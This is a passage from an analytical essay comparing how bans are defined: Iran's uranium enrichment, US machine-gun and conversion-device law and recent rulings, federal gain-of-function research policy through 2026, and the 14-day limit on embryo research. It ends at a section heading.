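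Western supporters of a cap argue mainly that Iran will not agree to zero enrichment and that bombing cannot remove its knowledge. In their view, a verified limit that Iran accepts is safer than a stricter one it rejects. Acton would accept a larger programme than Washington wants in return for precise terms and careful verification.

The historical record modestly favours a cap over a ban. Iran complied with a cap for more than three years, whereas its suspensions of 2003 and 2004 each collapsed within about a year. The 2003 dispute over centrifuge parts also shows that a ban needs to be defined as carefully as a cap, including whether it covers research, the production of feed gas, or centrifuges in storage. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden plants under a ban, which is the hardest part of verifying a cap.

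A ban on all enrichment would be safer if Iran agreed to it and complied, because rebuilding an enrichment industry takes longer than raising the enrichment level in an existing one. The United States and Iran have at times been close to compromising on a temporary suspension. In June 2026 Trump suggested that 15 years would be enough, and Iran was open to a shorter period, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). By October it was unclear whether the United States still insisted on a full ban, since Vance asked only for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity. A suspension would stop enrichment temporarily and let Iran keep its claim to a right to enrich, but it would revive the argument over expiry dates.

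Under either arrangement, inspectors would first have to find and measure the 440 kilograms. If they could account for only 90 percent of it, the missing 44 kilograms would contain about enough uranium-235 for one bomb.

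## Bans defined by mechanism: machine guns and conversion devices

A limit on uranium enrichment works only while inspectors can measure the uranium, but an examiner can apply a ban defined by mechanism by taking a device apart to see how it works. American federal law defines machine guns by their mechanism. It closely restricts guns that keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger back, but allows most semi-automatic guns, which fire one shot for each pull.

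### The definition and the laws behind it

Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or can readily be restored to fire more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". The definition sets no rate of fire or calibre. The mechanism is a proxy for the danger that one person could spray a crowd with bullets. It was a good proxy in 1934, when hardly any other gun that a person could carry fired so fast.

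The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed machine guns rather than banning them, because Congress doubted its power to regulate guns within a single state. The tax was $200 each time a gun was made or transferred. Judge James Hendrix put this at roughly $5,000 in today's money in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, a 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. A buyer also has to submit fingerprints and a photograph, then wait for approval from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which lists every such gun and its owner in a central registry. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. The Act applied the same rules to silencers and to short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, but not to ordinary handguns.

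The Gun Control Act of 1968 extended the definition to a machine gun's frame and to sets of parts intended to convert another weapon into one. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 added single parts made solely for that purpose. A conversion device is therefore legally a machine gun even if its owner has no gun to fit it to.

The 1986 Act also turned the tax and registration scheme into a partial ban. Section 922(o) of the federal criminal code forbids anyone except government bodies to possess or transfer a machine gun, unless someone lawfully possessed that gun before 19 May 1986, so the civilian supply can't grow. ATF's registry held about 741,000 machine guns in 2021, but police forces, manufacturers and dealers have most of them. Ordinary civilians can buy only about 176,000, according to a count that ATF released in 2016, and these often sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

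Crimes with registered civilian machine guns are extremely rare. Accounts usually mention only two or three killings since 1934, one of them by a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, in 1988. The freeze is probably not the main reason, because such crimes were already rare before 1986. Registration may explain more, since few people planning a crime would give the government their fingerprints and wait weeks for approval.

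### Bump stocks

An engineer can look for a way to fire quickly that a mechanical definition doesn't cover. The bump stock replaces a semi-automatic rifle's shoulder stock and, as the UNC School of Government explains, uses the recoil to bounce the gun against the shooter's stationary finger. Courthouse News cites a government estimate of 400 to 800 shots a minute with a bump stock, compared with about 60 for an ordinary semi-automatic weapon.

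ATF told a manufacturer in 2010 that its bump stock was not a machine gun. In October 2017 a gunman used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas, and in 2018 ATF reversed its position. Owners had about 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in. A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, exaggerates when it says the rule retroactively made criminals of millions of Americans. Owners had time to comply, and ATF estimated that manufacturers had sold at most about 520,000 bump stocks. But it is fair to criticize ATF for interpreting the same words in opposite ways within a decade.

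Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, surrendered two bump stocks and sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Garland v. Cargill* that ATF had exceeded its authority (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the movement of the trigger itself. With or without a bump stock, the shooter must release and reset the trigger before the next shot, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. Thomas added that the rifle would not fire "automatically" in any case, because the shooter must also keep pushing it forward.

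Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied the phrase to what the shooter does. In her dissent, quoted in The Trace (2024), she argued that after a single pull the gun keeps firing "without any human input beyond maintaining forward pressure". On this reading, the first pull is the single function, and the trigger's later movements are just part of the gun's mechanism.

Thomas had a good answer to this. Some shooters can produce the same bouncing effect with an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, as the dissent acknowledged. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Supreme Court Upholds the Rule of Law*, Thomas argued that ordinary rifles would be machine guns too if one pull plus forward pressure were enough. A bump stock makes the technique much easier, but ease is not part of the definition.

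The majority also observed, as Townhall reports, that Congress could have based the definition on rate of fire. Such a test would have covered bump stocks however they worked, but it would have been harder to apply, because a practised shooter can fire a semi-automatic rifle faster than a beginner can. Regulators would have needed a threshold and a standard way of testing, and manufacturers could have designed devices to stay just below the threshold, as in Korobkin's example of a man who plays his stereo at 99 decibels.

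Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority but wrote separately that Congress would have to amend the law to outlaw bump stocks, according to the ABA Journal. Four days after the ruling, a Republican senator blocked an attempt to pass a ban by unanimous consent. More than a dozen states ban the devices under their own laws.

### Forced-reset triggers

Forced-reset triggers have raised a dispute over the same phrase. After each shot, the gun's mechanism pushes the trigger forward, so a shooter who keeps pressing it can fire rapidly. In 2021 ATF classified the best-known model, made by Rare Breed Triggers, as a machine gun. A federal judge in New York blocked the company's sales in 2023. In July 2024, a month after *Cargill*, a federal judge in Texas rejected ATF's classification because the trigger still moves for every shot.

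The Justice Department settled with Rare Breed in May 2025, agreeing to stop treating the company's devices as machine guns and to return those it had seized. Rare Breed promised not to design any for pistols and to enforce its patents against imitators. The legal definition of a machine gun gives no basis for treating pistols differently, since the trigger moves for every shot on both pistols and rifles. The government was presumably worried about fast-firing guns that are easy to conceal, and it used the settlement to restrict something the statute did not cover. Democratic attorneys general sued the following month to stop the government from returning the devices to people in their states.

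Congress has not changed the definition in response to either device, so buyers can now come close to a machine gun's rate of fire without breaking federal law.

### Conversion devices

The law is clear that conversion devices are illegal. The best-known kind, often called a switch, fits Glock pistols and can be as small as a coin. The Justice Department says such parts can turn a semi-automatic gun into an illegal machine gun in seconds.

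Conversion devices are hard for the law to control because dealers legally sell large numbers of pistols that already contain nearly everything else a converted gun needs. The owner of a suitable pistol needs only one small, cheap part, which some people make on 3D printers. A country with reactor-grade uranium, by contrast, still needs a plant full of centrifuges to reach weapons grade. Openly released AI models raise a problem similar to that of conversion devices, since users can modify the models after release.

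ATF recovered 5,454 conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years, according to an NPR report excerpted in beSpacific's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*. The Justice Department reports that recoveries rose by 784 percent between 2019 and 2023. Some of this growth may reflect police getting better at recognizing the devices.

Recordings of gunfire also point to a real increase. ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire in American cities, recorded about 400 bursts of automatic fire in 2019 and about 5,600 in 2021. Its network also grew, but by far less than fourteenfold. Police found a converted pistol after a shooting in Sacramento that killed six people in April 2022. Police also suspected that gunmen used conversion devices to kill four people outside a nightclub in Birmingham, Alabama, in September 2024. There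 is no reliable national count of shootings with converted guns, so nobody knows how many deaths the devices have added.

Under the federal ban, registered machine guns are still rarely used in crime, but converted guns have spread among people who would never have registered a gun.

### State laws on convertible pistols

Some states have responded by restricting the pistol as well as the part. California's AB 1127 stops dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols that are easy to convert, mainly Glocks and their imitators. Maryland and Connecticut have passed similar laws. These laws work partly like safety standards, because a manufacturer can redesign the pistol and keep selling it. In late 2025 Glock began replacing many of its models with versions reportedly harder to convert. The laws are also very overinclusive, since the great majority of Glock owners never convert their guns.

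Federal judges have disagreed about whether states may enforce these laws while challenges continue. In July 2026, one judge denied a Justice Department request to halt California's law (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). Maryland's law was also still in force in October (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*).

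On 30 September 2026 Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban, finding that it probably violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Under the Supreme Court's current test, a state must show that such a law fits the country's history of firearms regulation. The ban exempted pistols made before October. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes Dooley's finding that the state had "no adequate explanation" for treating a pistol made on 30 September as safe to sell and an identical one made a day later as too dangerous. Connecticut said it would continue to defend the law.

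Section 922(o) similarly distinguishes a machine gun registered in early May 1986 from an identical one made that June. Legislators often exempt existing products to get a law passed, and the exemption makes the danger look less serious. But a ban on Glocks that people already owned would have been much harder to defend in court.

### The Texas ruling against parts of the 1934 Act

The National Firearms Act lost much of its force in 2026 through a tax cut unrelated to the definition of a machine gun. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that cut the Act's tax on silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a residual class of mostly concealable weapons to zero from January 2026. The law left the registration rules in place. Congress had based the Act on its power to tax, and those rules were lawful because they helped to collect the tax. Gun-rights groups and gun businesses sued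 the day Trump signed the law, and 15 states joined them.

Hendrix ruled in August 2026 that the rules for these untaxed weapons were unconstitutional because they no longer helped raise revenue. The government argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce could justify the rules, but Hendrix answered that Congress had never invoked that power in these provisions. He blocked enforcement only for the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 against injunctions that protect people outside a case.

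The Justice Department then applied the result to the whole country. It chose not to appeal, on Trump's orders according to CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling*. On 9 October ATF (2026) announced that it would stop enforcing the approval and registration rules for these weapons against anyone. Its director, Rob Cekada, wanted to avoid a confusing patchwork of rules, according to Durkin Richer's (2026) *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*. The president of Everytown, a gun-control group, accused Cekada of choosing which gun laws to enforce.

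The position by weapon is now as follows:

| Weapon | Federal tax on making or transferring | Federal approval and registration | 1986 freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns, including conversion devices | $200 | Required | Applies |
| Destructive devices, such as grenades | $200 | Required | Does not apply |
| Silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and the residual class | $0 | Not enforced, except in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process | Does not apply |

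Manufacturers, importers and dealers still owe an annual tax of $500 or $1,000, which the plaintiffs did not challenge. Congress has not repealed the registration rules, so a later attorney general could enforce them again against anyone the injunction does not protect.

The ruling had no immediate effect on machine guns. The same reasoning could invalidate their registration requirement if Congress cut the tax on them to zero, but section 922(o) would remain because it does not depend on the tax.

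### The challenge to the machine-gun ban

In a separate challenge to section 922(o), *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), a gun club and three individuals argue that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not let it forbid people to modify guns within one state. The case is before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The plaintiffs asked the full court to hear the case immediately, without the usual hearing before three judges, and on 4 November the judges refused by nine votes to eight.

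The order did not rule on the ban, and the appeal remains undecided. A three-judge panel would have to follow the court's earlier decisions, including one from 1997 that upheld section 922(o). The eight judges who voted for a full hearing did not necessarily oppose the ban. They included appointees of Presidents Obama and Biden, and the order does not give their reasons.

Only two of the eight, Judges Andrew Oldham and James Ho, explained themselves. Oldham, writing for both, noted that the court had already agreed to reconsider the federal law against gun possession by felons. He thought section 922(o) might be more vulnerable because it does not mention a connection with interstate commerce, which the felon law requires. He had written in an earlier case that he knew of no historical justification for banning machine guns.

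If the plaintiffs win, some people in those three states could probably apply to make new machine guns, including conversion devices, for the first time since 1986. They would still have to pay the $200 tax and register the weapons under the part of the 1934 Act that the Texas ruling left in place.

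## Bans defined by expected results: gain-of-function research on pathogens

US rules define risky pathogen research by the results that scientists expect, because officials who want to stop scientists from making a virus more dangerous have to decide before the experiment. A firearms examiner, by contrast, can take a gun apart to see whether it is a machine gun. The government has rewritten the definition several times since 2012, and in July 2026 it made the latest version the basis of a standing ban on federal funding.

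### Why "gain of function" is too broad

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the term covers much ordinary biology, including engineering bacteria to make human insulin and adapting influenza strains to grow well in hens' eggs for vaccines. The term also misses some dangerous changes, because a microbe can become harder to kill by losing something, such as the protein that a drug attacks.

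The disputed research is the much narrower set of experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Critics fear that an altered microbe could escape from the laboratory or that someone could copy it as a weapon. In 2024 federal officials replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", partly because the older term was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The older term returned a year later as "dangerous gain of function".

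### Six definitions since 2012

| Policy | Agents covered | Results covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 named agents and toxins | Any of seven listed results | Extra review |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More disease, or easier spread among mammals through the air | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Review by the health department before funding |
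| 2024 policy | A much longer list, plus likely pandemic pathogens | A set of listed results for each category | Two levels of review |
| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven listed results, if they could have significant societal consequences | Funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Nearly the same seven, if the consequences could be significant and negative | Funding prohibited, or allowed after review |

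The dispute began in 2011, when two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passes from one person to another. A federal advisory board asked journals to leave out key details but later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers observed a year-long moratorium, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the dual-use policy that the government issued in March 2012 and two more documents it issued in February 2013.

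Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led to the funding pause. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* quotes the pause's definition, which was fairly narrow because it named three kinds of virus and two kinds of change. Studies of natural strains could continue unless scientists could reasonably expect to make those strains more dangerous. The White House also asked researchers without federal money to pause voluntarily, Newsday reported. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later let about half of the roughly 20 affected projects go ahead.

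The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Only a handful of projects reached the reviewers, partly because a pathogen had to be both very contagious and very deadly to qualify. Covid-19 then showed how much damage a virus with a low fatality rate can do, and in 2022 an advisory board proposed extending reviews beyond the deadliest pathogens, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022).

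The 2024 policy was broader than the 2017 framework but narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy kept a list of agents for one category of research and defined the other by expected results. NIH told its grantees that the listed agents included every microbe in the highest of four laboratory risk groups and most in the group below. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

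The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had spent a year preparing for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order replacing it, so nobody learned how well the policy would have worked.

The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, took its seven results almost word for word from the 2012 policy. The 2012 policy used them to identify which research on 15 agents needed a closer look, whereas the order used them to help determine which research, on any agent, would lose its funding. The order also dropped the 2012 policy's qualification that weakening a vaccine's effect counted only if the work had no clinical or agricultural justification. An overly broad list does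 little harm when it starts a review, because the reviewers can clear harmless projects, but it does much more harm when it defines a ban.

### The test in the 2026 policy

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a permanent policy, but it took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July and came out on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven results:

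1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening a useful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

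The three terms set different tests. "Seeks" depends on purpose, like the test in the Biological Weapons Convention, and "substantial risk" depends on a forecast. "Achieves" depends on what happened, so a permitted experiment can become forbidden once its results are known. The scientist must then stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

The ban applies to research with one of the seven results only if that research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples range from a surge of patients that impairs hospitals to lost trade in a farm commodity. The definition of a biological agent is broad enough to include bread mould, which spoils food, so this condition has to exclude nearly all harmless work.

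Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the results falls into a separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after an independent third-party body has reviewed it. The two categories differ only in how likely the listed result is, and the policy doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial. Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. If reviewers agreed that an experiment had a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, one could reasonably call that a substantial risk, which would prohibit the work, and another could call it merely non-trivial.

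The policy's likelihood test applies to the listed result, not to the eventual harm. Applied literally, this test can rank projects in the wrong order. For example, one experiment might be certain to change a microbe's host range but have only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Another might have a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The second experiment's overall risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times greater, yet the first meets the definition of prohibited research, while the second might qualify for review. Sensible reviewers would probably avoid this by ignoring very remote harms, although the policy contains no instruction to do so.

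Other parts of the policy also conflict. The opening section states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. The ban therefore includes a risk-benefit test of the kind officials normally use for licences. The policy also requires a risk mitigation plan for potential gain-of-function research, but specifies that the plan is not a way to allow such research. Presumably this means scientists must redesign the experiment until the danger is gone.

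The federal funding agencies jointly set up the single review body. Its members are to include government officials and outside experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, but the body is less independent of the government than its name suggests. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security, and the funding agency makes the final decision. A single body should at least be more consistent than separate panels at each agency.

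### Lists of pathogens and lists of results

The drafters describe the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". HHS says the policy focuses on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens".

A list of pathogens lets scientists quickly check whether the rules apply, but no list could have included the virus that causes Covid-19 before 2020. A rule based on expected results would have covered it from the start, as the chemical weapons treaty did with Novichok agents. Such a rule also avoids burdening harmless work on dangerous microbes, such as developing a better test for plague.

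The drawback of defining a ban by expected results is that each project now needs a forecast. The scientist makes the first forecast and must attest to it in writing. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, deciding whether the policy covers a project requires assessing its possible outcomes as well as identifying the agent.

The rules still rely on lists. The seven results form one, and the government will draw up another of "entities of concern," the countries, institutions and people it will bar from federally funded life-science research abroad. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess certain dangerous microbes and toxins, still uses a list as well. The 2024 policy's mix of lists and forecasts was practical because easy cases could be decided from the list and only the rest needed forecasts.

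### Mirror organisms

The policy's most specific prohibition is in a footnote, under which the "creation of mirror organisms" counts as making an agent more harmful. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules.

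The footnote on mirror organisms is one of the few places where the policy bans something before anyone can do it. A ban does the least harm at that stage, since no laboratory has to close and no patient loses a treatment. But the footnote does not define a mirror organism, and the most closely related legal research is already valuable. Chemists make mirror-image versions of small proteins as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules are plainly not organisms, but it is less clear when a project to assemble more and more of a mirror cell's machinery would carry a substantial risk of creating one.

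### Computer models and private money

Purely computational research remains legal even if it designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory. A White House group will monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter the month before asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Screening would catch some dangerous designs when someone tries to turn them into a physical organism.

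There are good reasons for the exemption. A computer model cannot leak out of a laboratory and infect anyone, and the same software can help to design vaccines. But the policy includes information hazards among the possible societal consequences, and a published design for a dangerous virus would be such a hazard even if its author had done no laboratory work.

The ban also applies only to federally funded research. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research in the United States. Private companies and foundations can still fund it, subject to other laws such as the controls on listed microbes. A university that takes federal money must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but this requirement does not prohibit the work. Someone could therefore use a federal grant to design an agent and private money to make it without breaching the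 funding ban.

Institutions that break the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, a severe penalty for those that depend on grants. New contract terms also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, under which courts can order people who defraud the government to repay three times its losses. Scientists can be penalised for failing to recognise that an unexpected result brings their work under the policy, whereas those who report a harmless project lose only time. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared outside the policy. These rules encourage researchers to over-report or to choose another subject.

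### Three projects under the test

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which changes would let an influenza virus escape the current vaccine, so that manufacturers can prepare the next one. If the laboratory only compares viruses collected from patients, it makes nothing new, and the policy probably doesn't cover the work. If it creates altered live viruses that the vaccine no longer stops, it is almost by definition seeking the second result on the policy's list. One reviewer might prohibit the work because a strain that leaked from the laboratory could fill hospitals. Another might answer that influenza regularly escapes vaccines in nature, so one more strain would add little danger, and that the footnote on medical benefits seems to apply.

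In another laboratory, researchers study how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. If the work produces a resistant strain, it achieves the third result. Tuberculosis makes more than 10 million people ill each year, so a reviewer could easily find that the strain might have serious consequences. But resistant tuberculosis is already widespread, and a laboratory strain that other drugs can still kill would add little to the danger to the public. Reviewers could disagree because the policy does not specify whether to count all the harm the microbe could do or only the harm the experiment adds. Counting only the added harm seems more sensible, since otherwise almost any change to a common and deadly pathogen would qualify.

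The results of host-range research are harder to predict. To test a drug, scientists may adapt a human virus so that it infects mice. The fifth result covers this work because it includes any change in host range, even one that makes the virus less suited to people. A reviewer who expects the adapted virus to be weaker in humans would see no serious consequence and let the work continue. A more cautious reviewer would want evidence that the virus is weaker, and getting it might require doing the experiment. The bird flu studies of 2011 would be much easier to classify, because their purpose was to make a deadly virus spread between mammals.

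### The projects suspended since 2025

NIH's experience under the 2025 order shows that these disagreements are real. *Implementation Update* (2025), issued two days after the order, stopped new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, a second NIH notice, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), terminated funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspended the rest, and ruled out exceptions. Grantees had until 30 June to find any projects that NIH had missed.

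By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them, 12 of which NIH had flagged as involving drug resistance or evading detection. Most of the 22 used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. In a letter to the White House, NIH identified another 172 awards for possible suspension.

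Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled the agency's own experts, who had judged nearly a dozen of the suspended tuberculosis studies to be safe. NIH defended this in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that staff at its infectious-disease institute had been asked only to list projects that might fall under the order, but had "inappropriately" gone on to decide which ones did. Memoli restored the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to follow under the new policy.

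If NIH's account is right, the argument was partly about who had the authority to decide. A short pause for every doubtful project would also be a defensible precaution, but this pause had no fixed end, and the new policy was many months late. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had stopped tuberculosis experiments that scientists had performed safely for more than 40 years.

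### Arguments over the 2026 policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presents the policy as the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argues that some research is too risky to pursue, and that researchers and funders should be accountable for assessing the danger. HHS says the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Its preparedness office, ASPR, describes the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies.

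Many scientists dispute the word "clear". ASM (2026) calls the difference between prohibited and potential research "ambiguous as written" and warns that broad definitions and heavy penalties together will weaken preparedness for outbreaks. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. It also quotes Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, as saying that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

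Lipsitch's criticism carries the most weight because he shares the policy's aim and had praised the clarity of the 2024 version. The policy's text also supports his criticism. Reviewers could stop much of tuberculosis research if they treated every listed result on a serious pathogen as dangerous, or approve almost anything if they discounted remote harms and gave great weight to medical benefits. Gronvall's claim about motive is harder to establish, since the policy explicitly protects work on medical products, but a chilling effect is still likely. *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, an earlier Lawfare essay, predicted that scientists would avoid too wide a range of research for fear of breaking vague rules.

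Supporters can fairly reply that no one could write a definition that anticipates every experiment, and that a precise one would be easy to design around, as bump stock makers did with the definition of a machine gun. Worked examples and published decisions could reduce the uncertainty without changing the definition. The review body has to report on its recommendations every year, and those reports might gradually form something like case law.

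### Guidance by December 2026

The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the agencies' guidance. It is inconsistent about timing too, since another passage gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that existing suspensions continue until the review body and the guidance are both in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

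Neither the guidance nor any reviewers' names were easy to find in early December, so the agencies may have missed their deadlines or met them with little publicity. NIH published a draft policy on laboratory safety in August, *Request for Comment* (2026), but it covers handling biological hazards in general and does not explain which research is prohibited.

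## A time limit: the 14-day rule for human embryo research

The 14-day rule forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks. An inspector applying the rule only needs to know when the embryo was made, whereas reviewers of pathogen research have to predict what an experiment will produce. Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended raising the limit to 30 days.

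### Where the number came from

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The following year, a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research. The proposal never became American law, but scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

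Britain set up its own inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive outside a woman's body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. It chose this limit mainly because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and shows where the body will form. An embryo can form two streaks and become identical twins, but it cannot become twins after this stage. Until then, it is not settled whether the embryo will become one individual or two.

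The committee did not think that anything decisive happens on day 14. It described development as continuous, with no single stage at which research obviously had to stop, but concluded that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". It had several limits to choose from:

| Limit | What happens then | Who favoured it in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | The embryo starts to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
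| Day 12 or 13 | Implantation ends | The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | The British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | The nervous system begins to develop | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Day 22 or 23 | The neural tube, the future brain and spinal cord, begins to close | Some who thought only pain mattered |
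| Much later, date unknown | The nervous system begins to work | Others who thought only pain mattered |

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in a freezer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) points out that "primitive streak rule" would be a more accurate name than "14-day rule".

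Research before the 14-day limit is legal only with a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which assesses each project. The HFEA cannot license research past the limit, however valuable the results might be. Researchers must destroy the embryos at the limit, so the rule does not save them.

### Objections from both sides

Warnock admitted that the number was partly arbitrary, but said the committee had not drawn it "out of a hat". A limit had to be easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". If the law had named only a biological stage, scientists and inspectors could have disagreed about what they saw under the microscope.

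Three of the committee's members opposed all research on embryos. They argued in their dissent that it is wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it, so a time limit would not make the research acceptable. The campaign group Right To Life UK takes the same view today. Its spokesperson says in *HFEA propose removal of 14 day limit for experimenting on human embryos* that embryos "should never be experimented on".

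Other critics see no moral change at two weeks and would allow more research. The ethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord argued this in an article reported by BioEdge and proposed a 28-day limit. The philosopher Ingmar Persson does see a change, because once the streak has formed, the embryo can only become a human being, whereas the earlier ball of cells also produces the placenta. But he thinks the special value of human beings comes mainly from mental powers such as self-consciousness, which an embryo lacks on both day 13 and day 16.

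These objections are good arguments against treating day 14 as a moral boundary, which the committee never claimed it was, but they are weaker against having a clear limit somewhere. Members of Parliament could vote for the 14-day limit for incompatible reasons, which a law based on one theory of the embryo would not have allowed.

### When the limit began to matter

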